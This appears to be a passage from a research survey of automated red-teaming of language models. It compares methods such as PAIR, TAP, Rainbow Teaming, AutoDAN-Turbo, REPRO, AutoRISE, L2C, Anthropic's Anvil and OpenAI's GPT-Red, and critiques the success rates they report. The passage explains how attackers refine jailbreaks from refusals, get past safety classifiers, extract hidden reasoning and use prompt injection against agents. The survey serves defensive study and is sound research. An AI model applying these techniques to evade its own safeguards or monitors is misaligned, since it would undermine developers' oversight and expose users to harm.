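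The rates describe collections of specialised attack programs. Programs that got past the checks on replies tended to fail against the checks on messages, and vice versa. Level 7 was not beaten because no single program beat all of levels 3 to 6. To beat it, the coach would need to see the right specialised programs together and combine them without breaking any of them. Averaging over an archive of opponents can favour a player that copes with all of them, but the coach still has to be able to write such a player.

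Dharna and colleagues then evolved defences, starting from levels 3 to 6. Each defence had to keep answering harmless questions, since blocking every message would make it useless. They tested each one against 18 of the strongest attackers, three for each level that the attackers had beaten. Within ten revisions, every version of the method, including open-loop, produced defences that stopped all 18. They infer that automated self-play would probably close weaknesses as soon as it found them. The evidence is limited because the 18 attackers could not adapt to the new defences. Self-play can also train an attacker's weights, as with GPT-Red, which a later section covers.

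### Where coaching helped and where it stalled

He, Zhou and Sap (2026) ran the widest test of coaching across games in *SocialGym*, a set of 22 games that includes bargaining and Werewolf, another game of hidden roles. The rules determine every result, so no model has to judge who won. Models studied transcripts of games they had played against themselves and wrote strategy playbooks. The results were mixed across models and games, and He, Zhou and Sap conclude that prompting alone doesn't reliably improve social play.

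Coaching is harder when the two sides of a game need different lessons. GPT-5 Mini was the best of ten models at playing for the majority in The Resistance, the game on which Avalon is based, but only average as a spy. A playbook for the majority would do little to improve its play as a spy. Other faults look easier to correct. In bargaining, for example, GPT-5 Mini accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half of what was at stake.

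Coaching also works only if the player still has something to learn. In blackjack, Zhang, Tang and colleagues measured each model over 900 games, with and without lessons from its losses. Llama 2 70B's win rate rose from 8% to 23%, while GPT-4's stayed at about 40%. GPT-3.5 and Qwen-72B gained one and two percentage points, which could be luck. One lesson was not to take risks with an already good hand, which GPT-4 presumably knew.

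But in poker, the same method of learning from losses gained Llama only 0.4 chips, compared with 1.6 for GPT-4. A weak player can follow a short rule about when to stop drawing cards, but poker advice about reading an opponent or choosing when to bluff helps only a player that can already judge those situations. The Catan results for Claude and Mistral fit the same pattern.

The number of rounds matters too. The balloon sellers improved without any step for rejecting bad advice, but they had at most five rounds, so bad advice had few chances to make them worse. The 2048 strategies went through 25 rounds of revision without such a step and showed no clear gain. In Catan and poker, where coaching helped strong models most clearly, the loop tested several versions of the prompt and kept the one that scored best.

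## Refining attacks from failed attempts in red-teaming

In red-teaming, the attacker is the player and each refusal by the target is a loss. The search described earlier is a useful example of how an attack develops because it is harmless. In it, Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%.

GEPA started from a plain instruction to answer the question and put the answer at the end in a fixed format. It tested new versions of this instruction on problems from the 2022 to 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. A rule barred changes to the task itself. Without it, the search could have succeeded immediately by telling the model to answer wrongly, which would have revealed nothing.

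The result was a single instruction to place before every question. It still contained the original request, with facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins in between.

With the trivia added, most of the model's responses ended with a copy of the answer placeholder. The original instruction had the same formatting rule and didn't cause this problem, so Agrawal and colleagues attribute the failures to the combination of trivia and a strict format. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the trivia distracted the model from the mathematics and train it to ignore distractions, when a clearer formatting rule might have been enough.

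The methods below attack safety training and use a model, instead of an answer key, to judge each attempt. They differ mainly in how much information they keep from failed attempts.

### One conversation, then a tree

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which keeps an attacker model's failed attempts in a single conversation so that it can improve on them. The attacker's goal is to get the target model to produce content it should refuse to produce. The attacker writes an attempt, the target replies, and the judge accepts or rejects the result. After a rejection, the attacker receives its attempt, the reply and the verdict, then writes a new attempt and an assessment of how it improves on the earlier ones. Each attempt starts a new conversation for the target, so the target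 can't detect repeated requests for the same content.

Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel for each goal, with at most three attempts in each, so an attacker had at most two chances to revise its prompt after a refusal. Much of PAIR's success may come from making 30 different starts rather than from refining any one of them.

On 100 goals from the JailbreakBench collection, PAIR succeeded on 88% of goals against Vicuna, an open model with little safety training, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. It succeeded on 4% against Llama 2, and on 3% and 0% against two early Anthropic models. Successful attacks took between 10 and 56 queries on average, depending on the target. GCG, an older method that needs access to the target's weights, used about 256,000 queries per goal and succeeded on 56% of goals against Vicuna. People can also read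 PAIR's attempts and work out which tactics worked, whereas GCG produces meaningless strings of characters.

Chao and colleagues compared six candidate judges with the majority vote of three people on 100 replies. GPT-4 matched the vote most often, but it accepted 16% of the replies that the people had rejected. They chose Llama Guard, which accepted only 7% of those, although it missed 47% of the real successes. They also cut off each reply after 150 tokens, so the judge assessed little more than the opening. Both choices probably made PAIR's measured success rates too low.

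*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra et al., 2023) extends PAIR with branching and pruning. In its method, TAP, the attacker writes several variations at each step instead of one. An evaluator model discards those that look unlikely to work and sends the rest to the target. The evaluator then scores the target's replies, and the attacker writes the next variations from only the highest-scoring attempts. PAIR is the special case with one branch and no pruning.

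Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of goals with an average of 28.8 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with 37.7. Against GPT-4o, TAP succeeded on 94% and PAIR on 78%. Mehrotra and colleagues also tested TAP against GPT-4 Turbo with branching and pruning removed one at a time. Branching accounted for most of the extra successes, as the success rate fell from 84% to 48% without it. Removing pruning left the success rate within 12 points of the full method's but nearly doubled the number of queries.

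PAIR's success rate against GPT-4 was 48% in its own paper and 60% in the TAP paper. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) lists other published figures for PAIR against GPT-4, including 34% on JailbreakBench and 38.5% on HarmBench, a collection of 200 goals. These tests used different goals, judges and versions of GPT-4, so a 20-point gap between two attack methods means little unless the same people tested both.

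### Archives and libraries

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) keeps the attacks it finds, whereas PAIR and TAP start from scratch with each new goal. It builds on MAP-Elites, the grid method described earlier, in which each cell holds the best candidate of its kind. Here the candidates are attacks, and the axes might be the category of harm and the style of the attack.

In each round, the software picks an attack from the archive and the cell that the new attack should fill, whereas ordinary MAP-Elites finds the cell after making the change. According to *RainbowPlus* (2025), which builds on this method, a mutator language model then rewrites the attack, the target model answers it, and a judge model evaluates the answer. The new attack is compared only with the one already in the chosen cell, and according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), the winner is stored there.

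For the bicycle seller, one axis could be the secret the attacker wants, such as the lowest price or another customer's address. The other could be whether the attacker is friendly or demanding. A friendly attack that reveals the price could then be the starting point for a friendly attack on the address. This works when attacks with different goals can exploit the same weakness. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* gives such shared weaknesses as a reason for the design, because an attack that succeeds in one scenario may need only small changes to succeed in another.

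The archive stores attacks but doesn't record why they worked. The mutator receives an example and a description of the cell to fill, but no explanation of why the target refused an earlier attempt. So although a language model makes the changes, Rainbow Teaming is closer to the blind evolutionary search described at the start of this report than to a full coaching loop.

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024) describes a system that builds a library of attack strategies by comparing attempts. In the warm-up stage, an attacker makes a series of attempts at each goal, and a scorer rates every reply. The software then picks two attempts at the same goal at random and compares their scores. If one did better, another model summarises the strategy behind the improvement, and the software adds it to the library unless it is already there. The attacker can use this library in later attacks, including attacks on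 other goals.

Comparing two attempts at the same goal helps separate what changed the result from what the attacker does every time, just as comparing wins with losses does in ordinary coaching. But a reply can also score higher by chance, because the target and the scorer both vary between runs. The warm-up doesn't rerun attempts to check whether the strategy caused the difference, so it can store a chance improvement as a lesson. The mistake may become apparent later, when attacks that use the lesson keep failing.

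Alotaibi and Ahmed list AutoDAN-Turbo's original HarmBench success rates as 87.8% against GPT-4 and 36.6% against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. TAP's published HarmBench rates against the same models were 43.7% and 5.5%. AutoDAN-Turbo's reuse of lessons from other goals may explain part of the gap. But HarmBench's developers tested TAP, while AutoDAN-Turbo's developers tested their own method, so the effort and the number of queries may also have differed.

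### PAIR and TAP against models from 2026

Most of the target models in these experiments are now two or three years old. Franco (2026) tested PAIR and TAP on three much newer models, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. The tests used 7,826 goals in ten categories of harm. A fast scorer guided each search, and five judge models from five companies later reviewed every apparent success. An attack counted only if at least four of them judged the reply harmful.

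For comparison, Franco also ran two methods that don't use the target's replies. PAP rewords a request once, and H4RM3L applies fixed disguises to the text. The table gives the share of attempts that the panel confirmed. In the TAP and PAP rows, an attempt is one complete attack on one goal, however many queries it took.

| Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
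| PAIR, on part of the goals | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| PAP, one rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| H4RM3L, fixed disguises | 0.2% | 0.04% | not run |

TAP's rates in the table are far below the 90% it reached against GPT-4 in 2023. PAIR's rates of 7.7% and 4.7% are higher than the 3% and 0% that Chao and colleagues measured on two of Anthropic's early models. But the attackers, goals and judges all changed in between, so these results don't show whether Anthropic's newer models are more or less resistant to these methods than its early ones.

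The judging made an especially large difference to PAIR. The panel confirmed only 15.5% of the successes that the scorer flagged against Opus 4.8. Since the panel confirmed 333, the scorer must have flagged about 2,150 of the 4,346 attempts. If the scorer had been the only judge, PAIR's success rate would have been about 49% instead of 7.7%.

Franco concludes that attacks which adapt to refusals do much better than static ones. TAP clearly beat PAP against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but it also sends several attempts per goal, and a method with more tries should win more often even if it learns nothing between them.

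The timing of the successes raises the same doubt. TAP's first step, before the attacker has read any reply from the target, accounted for 247 of 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. (These totals don't match the confirmed counts of 393 and 685, so the shares are approximate.) About half of the successes therefore can't have come from studying refusals. The other half came after at least one round of feedback, but fresh attempts might have succeeded on some of those goals too.

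Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of the TAP and PAP attempts. An empty response can't be harmful, and it gives the attacker nothing to diagnose. Among answered attempts, TAP succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1, so Fable 5's advantage under TAP came mostly from answering less often. PAP succeeded far less often against Fable 5 than against the other two, even among answered attempts.

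The figures for Fable 5.1 need extra caution because Franco added it in a later round with a newer attacker model, which also served as TAP's scorer. Some of the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 may therefore come from the attacker. The study didn't include Rainbow Teaming, which uses an archive, or AutoDAN-Turbo, which uses a library, so it can't show whether either approach would have found more.

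### REPRO

REPRO, from October 2026, combines most of these ideas in one loop. Alotaibi and Ahmed built it to run on a single consumer graphics card, using a compressed version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, as both attacker and coach. They wanted the structure of the search to make up for the model's weakness.

For each goal, REPRO starts with 24 candidates and sends each to the target. Qwen3-8B, another small open model, judges the replies. If it accepts a reply, the search for that goal ends. Otherwise, REPRO sorts the refusals into six types: an ethical objection, a safety warning, a claim to lack the ability, a change of subject, a flat refusal, and confusion about the request. REPRO has a ranked list of alternative strategies for each type, whereas PAIR leaves the attacker to work out what a refusal means. If the preferred strategy fails, REPRO moves to the next on the list, and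 it records which ones it has tried for each goal.

The diagnosis doesn't settle the choice of strategy by itself. REPRO treats that choice as a bandit problem, like the division of test games among candidates described earlier, except that here each strategy is a slot machine. It gives every strategy a weight:

```
weight = 0.4 × estimated success rate × (1 + average score)
       + 0.4 × match with the current diagnosis
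       + 0.2 × √( log(uses of all strategies) / uses of this one )
```

The first line of the formula favours strategies that have worked before. The second favours those that suit the latest refusals, although REPRO measures this only by keyword overlap. The third gives a bonus to strategies REPRO has rarely tried. After 100 uses across all strategies, one used 4 times gets a bonus of 0.21, and one used 40 times gets 0.07. REPRO then picks a strategy at random, and those with higher weights are more likely to be picked. Alotaibi and Ahmed call this a hybrid form of Thompson Sampling. Standard Thompson Sampling draws a random value from each option's range of plausible success rates, whereas this formula uses the average of the range.

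The attacker uses the chosen strategy and the feedback to rewrite the best candidates. For crossover, it identifies the strengths of two or three successful parents and writes new candidates that combine them. It then evaluates the new candidates and discards those it predicts will fail, which reduces the number of queries to the target. The three best candidates from the previous round are carried over unchanged.

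If a diagnosis calls for a strategy that isn't in REPRO's library, the attacker writes one and adds it. The library began with 37 handwritten strategies and grew to 58. REPRO also caches successful attacks, and up to 8 of the 24 starting candidates for a new goal come from this cache.

Alotaibi and Ahmed report success on 100% of goals for each of 36 target models. They tested all 36 on 50 goals from AdvBench, an older collection, and also tested smaller groups on JailbreakBench or HarmBench. The newest targets, such as GPT-5-nano and Grok 4.1, date from 2025. In 211 logged searches against five of the targets, the median number of queries per goal was 24.

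But REPRO starts with 24 candidates, and in more than half of the logged searches one of these succeeded, so REPRO never diagnosed a refusal, chose a new strategy or combined two attacks. Those steps could only help with the harder goals. Each later round uses 21 queries, because the three candidates kept from the previous round don't need another test. The searches took 161 queries on average, and the longest took 5,589.

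The cache probably solved many of the easy goals. REPRO attacked the targets one after another, and later targets faced attacks that had already worked on earlier ones, so the 36 results are not independent. In 50 searches against GPT-4o Mini on JailbreakBench, apparently with the cache switched off, the median search took 66 queries, or two rounds after the start. Even there, sorting the refusals had no measurable benefit in an ablation covered in a later section.

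Alotaibi and Ahmed attach two caveats to the 100% figure. The judge that guides the search also produces the reported success rate, and the search stops as soon as that judge accepts a reply. The figure therefore means that every search eventually produced a reply the judge accepted. If the judge, Qwen3-8B, wrongly accepts a harmless reply, REPRO counts the goal as achieved and never returns to it. This error is more likely in a long search because the judge evaluates more replies. A later section gives the arithmetic.

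To find out whether Qwen3-8B was too lenient a judge, they had GPT-4 and a larger Mistral model judge 365 of the same replies. In their table of counts, Qwen3-8B accepted 237 replies as successful attacks, the Mistral model 223, and GPT-4 189. GPT-4 rejected 54 (23%) of the replies that Qwen3-8B had accepted, and accepted only 6 that Qwen3-8B had rejected. These counts contradict their conclusion that Qwen3-8B was the stricter judge in most disagreements and that replacing it would therefore raise the reported rates. Swapped column labels can't explain the contradiction, because if the labels were switched back, the table's three rows would give different totals for the same judge.

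Alotaibi and Ahmed also re-scored the successful attacks from JailbreakBench and HarmBench with those benchmarks' judge instructions, though not their judge models, and all of the attacks passed. They recommend a further check by people and by a judge that takes no part in the search. Franco used a separate judge of this kind on other targets, and most of PAIR's apparent successes failed the check.

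REPRO's 100% success rate doesn't show that it is better than the older methods, because Alotaibi and Ahmed copied the rates for PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo from earlier papers instead of running them again. REPRO could also make thousands of queries, while PAIR was originally limited to 90. Their AdvBench table lists success rates against GPT-4 of 84% for TAP and 39% for PAIR, but the main results in TAP's paper are 90% and 60%.

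### Why one best attack is not enough

The bicycle seller can use only one prompt at a time, so its owner needs a single good one. GEPA keeps a varied pool of candidates during the search to avoid getting stuck, then returns the one with the best average. A red team's results, however, go to someone who has to repair the target and therefore needs to know about every weakness.

Suppose two red teams attack the bicycle seller with the same number of attempts, and each finds 100 attacks that reveal its lowest price. Their success rates are identical, but the first team has 100 versions of one trick, while the second has ten versions each of ten different tricks. The owner then blocks the first team's trick, which is also one of the second team's ten. All of the first team's attacks now fail, which makes the seller look safe, but 90 of the second team's attacks still work.

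A search that rewards only success tends to produce many near-copies of the same attack, since the easiest way to find another working attack is to make a small change to the last one. Rainbow Teaming counters this by making each attack compete only within its own cell. Variety also matters for training, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, because a model needs varied examples to learn to resist a wide range of attacks. *Rainbow Teaming* reports that models trained on attacks from the search became better at resisting both unseen attacks and further rounds of the same search, while remaining as capable and helpful as before. The search also found hundreds of effective prompts in each of two other areas, question answering and cybersecurity.

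REPRO is less suited to this purpose. It keeps its candidates varied while it searches, but it stops at the first attack its judge accepts, so it produces one failure per goal. It was designed to balance success against three other aims, including shorter attacks and attacks that work under different system instructions, but Alotaibi and Ahmed measured only success. In a separate experiment, they searched for a single attack that worked on all 50 AdvBench goals, and found one for each of three targets after 26 to 193 rounds. Such an attack may give the defender only one pattern to fix. They tested each attack on the same 50 goals they had used to develop it.

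Franco's results varied widely by goal category and attack method, which an overall success rate would not show. Under TAP, the success rate on cybersecurity goals was 11.4% for Opus 4.8 and about 1% for the two Fable models. Fable 5 was the most resistant of the three overall but the weakest on misinformation, where TAP and PAP together succeeded in 21.7% of attempts. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, TAP's success rate on child-safety goals fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, while PAP's rate across all goals rose from 0.4% to 7.6%. The attacker also changed, so the exact sizes of these shifts are uncertain. Still, a red team that had tested only TAP on child-safety goals would have reported an improvement and missed the increased vulnerability to PAP.

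Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest replaying the attacks saved in REPRO's cache whenever a developer updates a model, much as programmers rerun old tests after changing their code. The replay can show that a repaired fault has come back, but it works best alongside a new search because it can't reveal weaknesses that earlier searches missed.

A grid doesn't guarantee useful variety either. The designer chooses the categories, and two cells may hold attacks that rely on the same fault, so the number of filled cells can exceed the number of distinct weaknesses. An empty cell may mean that the target resists that kind of attack or that the mutator is bad at writing it. Running the same search on a model with little safety training would help tell these apart. If the cell fills for that model but stays empty for the real target, the target's resistance is the more likely explanation.

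## Evolving whole attack strategies, and what AI laboratories use

REPRO can rewrite an attack and add a strategy to its library. But its developers set the procedure for this in advance, including the 24 starting candidates and the six types of refusal, so it can't correct a fault in that procedure. Newer systems also search over possible procedures.

Suppose an attacker wants the bicycle seller's lowest price. PAIR revises the message it sends, and AutoDAN-Turbo's library supplies strategies that worked on other goals. A search over methods instead revises the program that writes the messages. The search can change how many drafts the program writes, which techniques it combines, and how it divides its attempts among this seller and others.

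### An agent that edits the attack program

*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) puts the whole attack procedure in one Python file. A coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, may change anything in the file. Separate software, which the agent can't edit, runs the file for five minutes and scores the attacks. The software then reports how each technique did, how each target responded, and why the judges ruled as they did.

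The agent reads this report and its own notes from earlier cycles. It forms a hypothesis about why the score changed and makes an edit to test it. The software keeps the edit if the score rises and otherwise restores the previous version.

The score combines five measures:

```
score = 0.60 × share of attempts that succeed
      + 0.10 × average difference between the attacks
      + 0.10 × share of attacks unlike any in the last three cycles
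      + 0.10 × share of harm categories with at least three successes
      + 0.10 × share of targets with at least one success
```

The last four measures are meant to stop the search from producing many copies of one attack, but they carry little weight. An agent that gives up on one of the eight harm categories loses 0.0125 points, and a rise of just over two percentage points in the success rate makes up for that. The agent can also raise the success rate by having the program attempt easy categories more often.

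An unchanged program tends to repeat its attacks, so its score on the third measure, novelty, falls from one cycle to the next even if the attacks work as well as before.

The rule for keeping edits may also be flawed. In the published algorithm, each edit has to beat the previous cycle's score, even if the software rejected that cycle's edit. Suppose the current program scores 0.70 and an edit lowers this to 0.50. The software restores the old program, but the next edit has to beat only 0.50, so a version scoring 0.60 would replace the better one. The actual code may instead compare each edit with the last version it kept.

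Three models from different companies judge the replies, and at least two must agree that an attack succeeded. Gautam and colleagues first gave the judges the marking instructions from an existing benchmark, StrongREJECT. On 100 replies from JailbreakBench that people had labelled, fewer than half of the successes the judges reported were real. The judges were counting replies that discussed a dangerous subject without giving harmful help. With new instructions to check whether a reply would help someone do harm, 82.5% of the successes they reported on the same replies were real.

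Gautam and colleagues ran three versions of the agent against GPT-4.1, for 30 cycles each, to find out what being able to edit code adds. All three started with the same nine attack techniques and received the same kind of report. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| What the agent could change | Best cycle | Average of cycles 18–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, such as how often to use each technique | 55% | 46% |
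| Numbers and text, including new techniques | 83% | 64% |
| The whole program | 85% | 79% |

The agent that could change only numbers soon settled on the few techniques that worked against GPT-4.1 and then stopped improving. The second agent added seven techniques, but its largest gain came from rewriting the general instructions to suit the target. Each new technique made the attacks more novel for only a cycle or two. The third agent wrote eight functions, each combining two or more of the original techniques. It also wrote code that chose an approach based on the category of harm.

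The best cycles of the last two agents were only two percentage points apart. Letting the agent edit code would therefore have helped a red team little if it needed one strong program, but more if it wanted a steady supply of new attacks. Repeated runs could also differ by several points, as they did with GEPA. Because all three agents began with nine working techniques, the experiment doesn't show what an agent could invent without them.

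Gautam and colleagues also used the method to build two collections of 200 attacks each. They developed one against four moderately resistant models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, and the other against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. Building both took about 15 hours and $116 in model fees. On models not used in the search, the first collection's success rate was 17 points higher than that of the best existing collection. Some of this lead may come from the attacks being new, since developers have had time to train their models against older public collections. The second collection gained up to 16 points on well-defended models, where the older attacks mostly failed.

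### Reorganising a team of agents

An attack procedure can also divide the work among several agents, for example one that plans, one that writes the attempt and one that reviews it. When the target refuses, the cause may be how these agents work together. *Learning to Coordinate* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a useful review that never reaches the agent preparing the final input. This problem is visible in a record of what each agent received, but not in the refusal itself.

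The L2C system represents the team as a graph, with an agent at each node and connections that determine who works first and who receives what. After each failed attempt, a controller model reads the target's reply, the verdict, the agents' inputs and outputs, and the remaining budget. It then runs the same team again, rewrites the agents' instructions, restructures the team, or locks the arrangement. After a lock, the agents keep responding to new refusals, but the system stops making decisions about how to organise them.

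Xing and colleagues trained the controller on the measured effects of its choices. From one point in a practice attack, they tried different actions and continued several times from each, much as Canale and Soulis replayed a blamed move. An action became a training example if it did clearly better than simply carrying on:

```
either  success rises by more than a set margin,
        and the extra cost stays within a set limit
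or      cost falls by more than a set percentage,
        and success falls by no more than the margin
```

Suppose the margin is five percentage points and the limit on extra tokens is 10%. Carrying on succeeds 40% of the time and uses a million tokens. Restructuring succeeds 60% of the time and uses 1.05 million, so it qualifies under the first rule. Locking succeeds 38% of the time and uses 700,000, so it qualifies under the second. The training data would label restructuring as the right choice, because success takes priority over saving tokens. If every continuation fails, that decision point gets no label, so the controller doesn't learn to save tokens by giving up.

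L2C therefore changes a model's weights before testing, and during testing it changes only how the team is organised. Each new goal starts with an empty history, so the controller keeps what it has learned about organising teams but not the details of earlier attacks.

Xing and colleagues compared L2C with two other systems that search over methods. AgenticRed evolves reusable red-teaming systems and passes knowledge from one generation to the next. EvoSynth evolves attack programs and repairs them when they fail. Both were frozen after development, whereas L2C goes on reorganising during each attack. (*Claudini*, also from 2026, has agents design attack algorithms.)

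The main test used 159 goals from HarmBench, with three searches per goal and a limit of eight million tokens per search. Xing and colleagues ran it with three attacking models against two targets, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4. Across the six combinations, L2C's success rate per search was 1.4 to 4.5 percentage points higher than EvoSynth's, and it used 36% to 37% fewer tokens.

The smaller gains in success could be luck. At a success rate of around 80%, the difference between two methods would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, even if all 477 searches per combination were independent. But L2C led in all six combinations, and its token savings were larger and more consistent. These savings don't include the compute used to train the controller, so only a red team that runs many searches would save compute overall.

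### Anvil

Anthropic announced its automated red-teaming system, Anvil, on 13 November 2026. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, describes it in detail. Anvil runs many Claude sessions in parallel, and each one attacks a target model protected by classifiers, which are separate models that screen messages and block dangerous ones. Researchers can suggest a few strategies at the start. Claude then reads each reply and decides what to try next.

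The sessions run independently, so this learning happens within a session. In more than 84% of the cybersecurity test sessions, Claude tried at least five times in a row to find the limits of what the classifier would allow. According to 智东西, only the researchers can carry anything from one session to another, by saving a successful strategy and giving it to later sessions. This makes Anvil more like PAIR than AutoRISE, whose agent keeps notes from cycle to cycle, though Anvil has a far stronger attacker and better tools than PAIR.

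Anthropic's main test of the system concerned biological weapons. Between April and September 2026, the company ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses, on three generations of its classifiers, using eight questions. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that an automated system then attacked the same classifiers with the same questions. It beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of classifier and question and equalled it in the other, in 24 to 48 hours rather than weeks or months. The roadmap doesn't name the system, but the figures match those for Anvil.

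Some of those wins may have been easy. In one bounty, testers worked for 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions, along with weaker ones for three others. Anthropic also set the standard and judged the result itself. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company decided in February 2026 to build a method at least as good as all its bounty participants together, and to assess this in a report. Still, Anvil's jailbreaks were more severe on average even when it had sent only as many requests as the human testers, so its lead doesn't come only from making more attempts.

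Researchers also compared the kinds of attack that people and Anvil had found. They had Claude describe the strategies in samples of the attack records and group them into 54 types. People and Anvil had both found 30 of these, people alone had found 18, and Anvil alone had found 6. Anvil scored higher on 21 of the 30 shared types. The six types that only Anvil had found had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only people had found.

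Anvil found 36 of the 54 types, while people found 48. A developer that replaced its human testers with Anvil would have missed a third of the known types, mostly weaker ones. These counts depend on how finely Claude divided the strategies and on which records were in the samples. Claude also powers the attacker, so it may have been better at distinguishing strategies that it uses itself.

In cybersecurity, the target had to complete an attack in a simulated environment without triggering its classifiers. Outside experts tried 22 of 24 combinations of task and model and reported success in 11. Anthropic checked the records and rejected nine of these because the experts had used other models with weaker or no safeguards to write or run some of the code. Anvil succeeded in all 24, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours.

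Anthropic's rule makes sense for testing a particular model's safeguards, since it doesn't count another model's work as the target's. But a real attacker could also use a second model, so the nine rejected successes may still point to a real danger, even though they reveal little about the target's defences.

When nearly every search succeeds, success rates show almost no benefit from the target's safeguards, so the number of messages is more informative. Most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages with the safeguards off, and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on. On the hardest set of tasks, Anvil needed about 2,800 messages per task. In the most extreme case, an attack required 28 times as many messages with the safeguards on.

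Anthropic also ran its previous best automated system, which could rewind a conversation and try another reply but had no tools for checking classifier scores or exploring complicated strategies. With a similar budget, Anvil completed 118 of 124 tasks and the older system completed 75. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of each tool. It would also overstate the tools' combined effect if the older system ran on a weaker Claude model, because Anvil generally succeeded more often when it ran on a stronger model. Similarly, in Catan and poker, strong models made better use of coaching than weak ones.

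The announcement reports tests of whether an attacker could extract a model's hidden reasoning. Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200, or 235 times as many. Anvil's first success may have come early by luck, and a strategy suggested by the researchers could have saved it much of the search. Its success on at least 38 of 76 tasks within about 102,200 requests is stronger evidence. The worst leaks found by Anvil and by the experts were about equally serious.

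### GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red improves the attacker by changing its weights. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (July 2026) explained that OpenAI started with a model that had no training as an attacker and had it play repeatedly against several defending models, which learned to resist attacks as it learned to make them. The training took place in simulated settings such as web browsers, email and code editors. It focused on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read while doing another task.

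In a 2025 experiment, people looked for weaknesses in an early version of GPT-5. OpenAI later gave GPT-Red the same task, and it found more successful attacks than they had. It also got Andon Labs' vending-machine agent to change its prices and cancel a customer's order. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red also discovered a type of prompt injection that the company's researchers hadn't seen before. Outside researchers found a very similar one at around the same time, so people could make this discovery too.

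GPT-Red is weaker at attacks that require a long conversation or use images. People still find things that it misses, and OpenAI sometimes gives it an attack that a person found and asks for every variation. This division of labour fits the Anvil results, in which people found more types of attack but Anvil usually got better results from the types that both found.

The four systems leave people with different things to read:

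| System | What changes as it learns | What carries over to the next attack | What people can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRISE | The attack program | The program and the agent's notes | Code, hypotheses, scores and sample replies |
| L2C | The controller's weights in training, then the team | The trained controller | Each version of the team, with the records behind each change |
| Anvil | The conversation within a session | Strategies that researchers save | Transcripts of the sessions |
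| GPT-Red | The attacker's weights | The trained attacker | The attacks and the targets' replies |

A defender can see GPT-Red's attacks and which ones worked, but has no written statement of what it has learned. If GPT-Red's success rate suddenly rises, the defender has to compare many attacks from before and after to find what changed. With AutoRISE, the defender can start with the edit that raised the score and the hypothesis behind it. The hypothesis may be wrong, but the defender can remove the edit and rerun the program to see whether the edit mattered.

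Training has an advantage when an attack depends on many small choices that are hard to describe in a note. The trained model also keeps the lessons without using any space in the prompt. However, training requires a great deal of computing power. OpenAI's researchers had worked on GPT-Red for more than a year, and the company doesn't plan to release it.

### Returning the findings to the defence

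GPT-Red's training includes the repair, because the defenders learn from the attacks as they encounter them. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, and reports that some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time against GPT-5 and less than 23% of the time against GPT-5.6. But GPT-5.6 had already been trained against this attacker, and these attacks, like those in the last Gandalf test, couldn't adapt to the new defences.

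Anthropic used three tests to track its repairs to the classifiers that protect hidden reasoning. The first replayed a fixed set of old attacks to check for regressions. In the second, Anvil adapted to each new version of the classifiers. The third measured how often people extracted hidden reasoning in real use.

| Test | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that got through | 31.5% | 0.4% |
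| Requests Anvil needed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Successful extractions in real use, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Successful extractions in real use, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The second and third rows give the number of requests after which half of Anvil's sessions had produced a substantial leak. The fixed attacks had almost stopped working, but an adaptive attacker needed only about three times as many requests as before. A developer that looked only at the first row would have greatly overestimated how well the repair worked.

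The figures from real use are reassuring because they come from people who weren't part of the experiment. But Anthropic cautions that it can't attribute the whole decline to Anvil, because it made other improvements during the same period.

A full Anvil test of a new classifier took about a day, which is slow for a team comparing many versions. Researchers therefore built a replay library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Claude starts from that strategy and can adapt it. This cut the test to three hours and ranked the classifiers in the same order of strength as the full test. The ranking could become less reliable if developers keep improving their classifiers against these 79 sessions.

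Agents can also carry out the repair. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 one type of failure at a time to fix, such as deception or compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, retrained the target model for about half an hour, and tried to improve its scores on safety tests while preserving its other abilities. The best methods reduced all ten types of failure in the study. The improvements also appeared on a test the agents hadn't used, and in models up to 4.7 times as large as the target.

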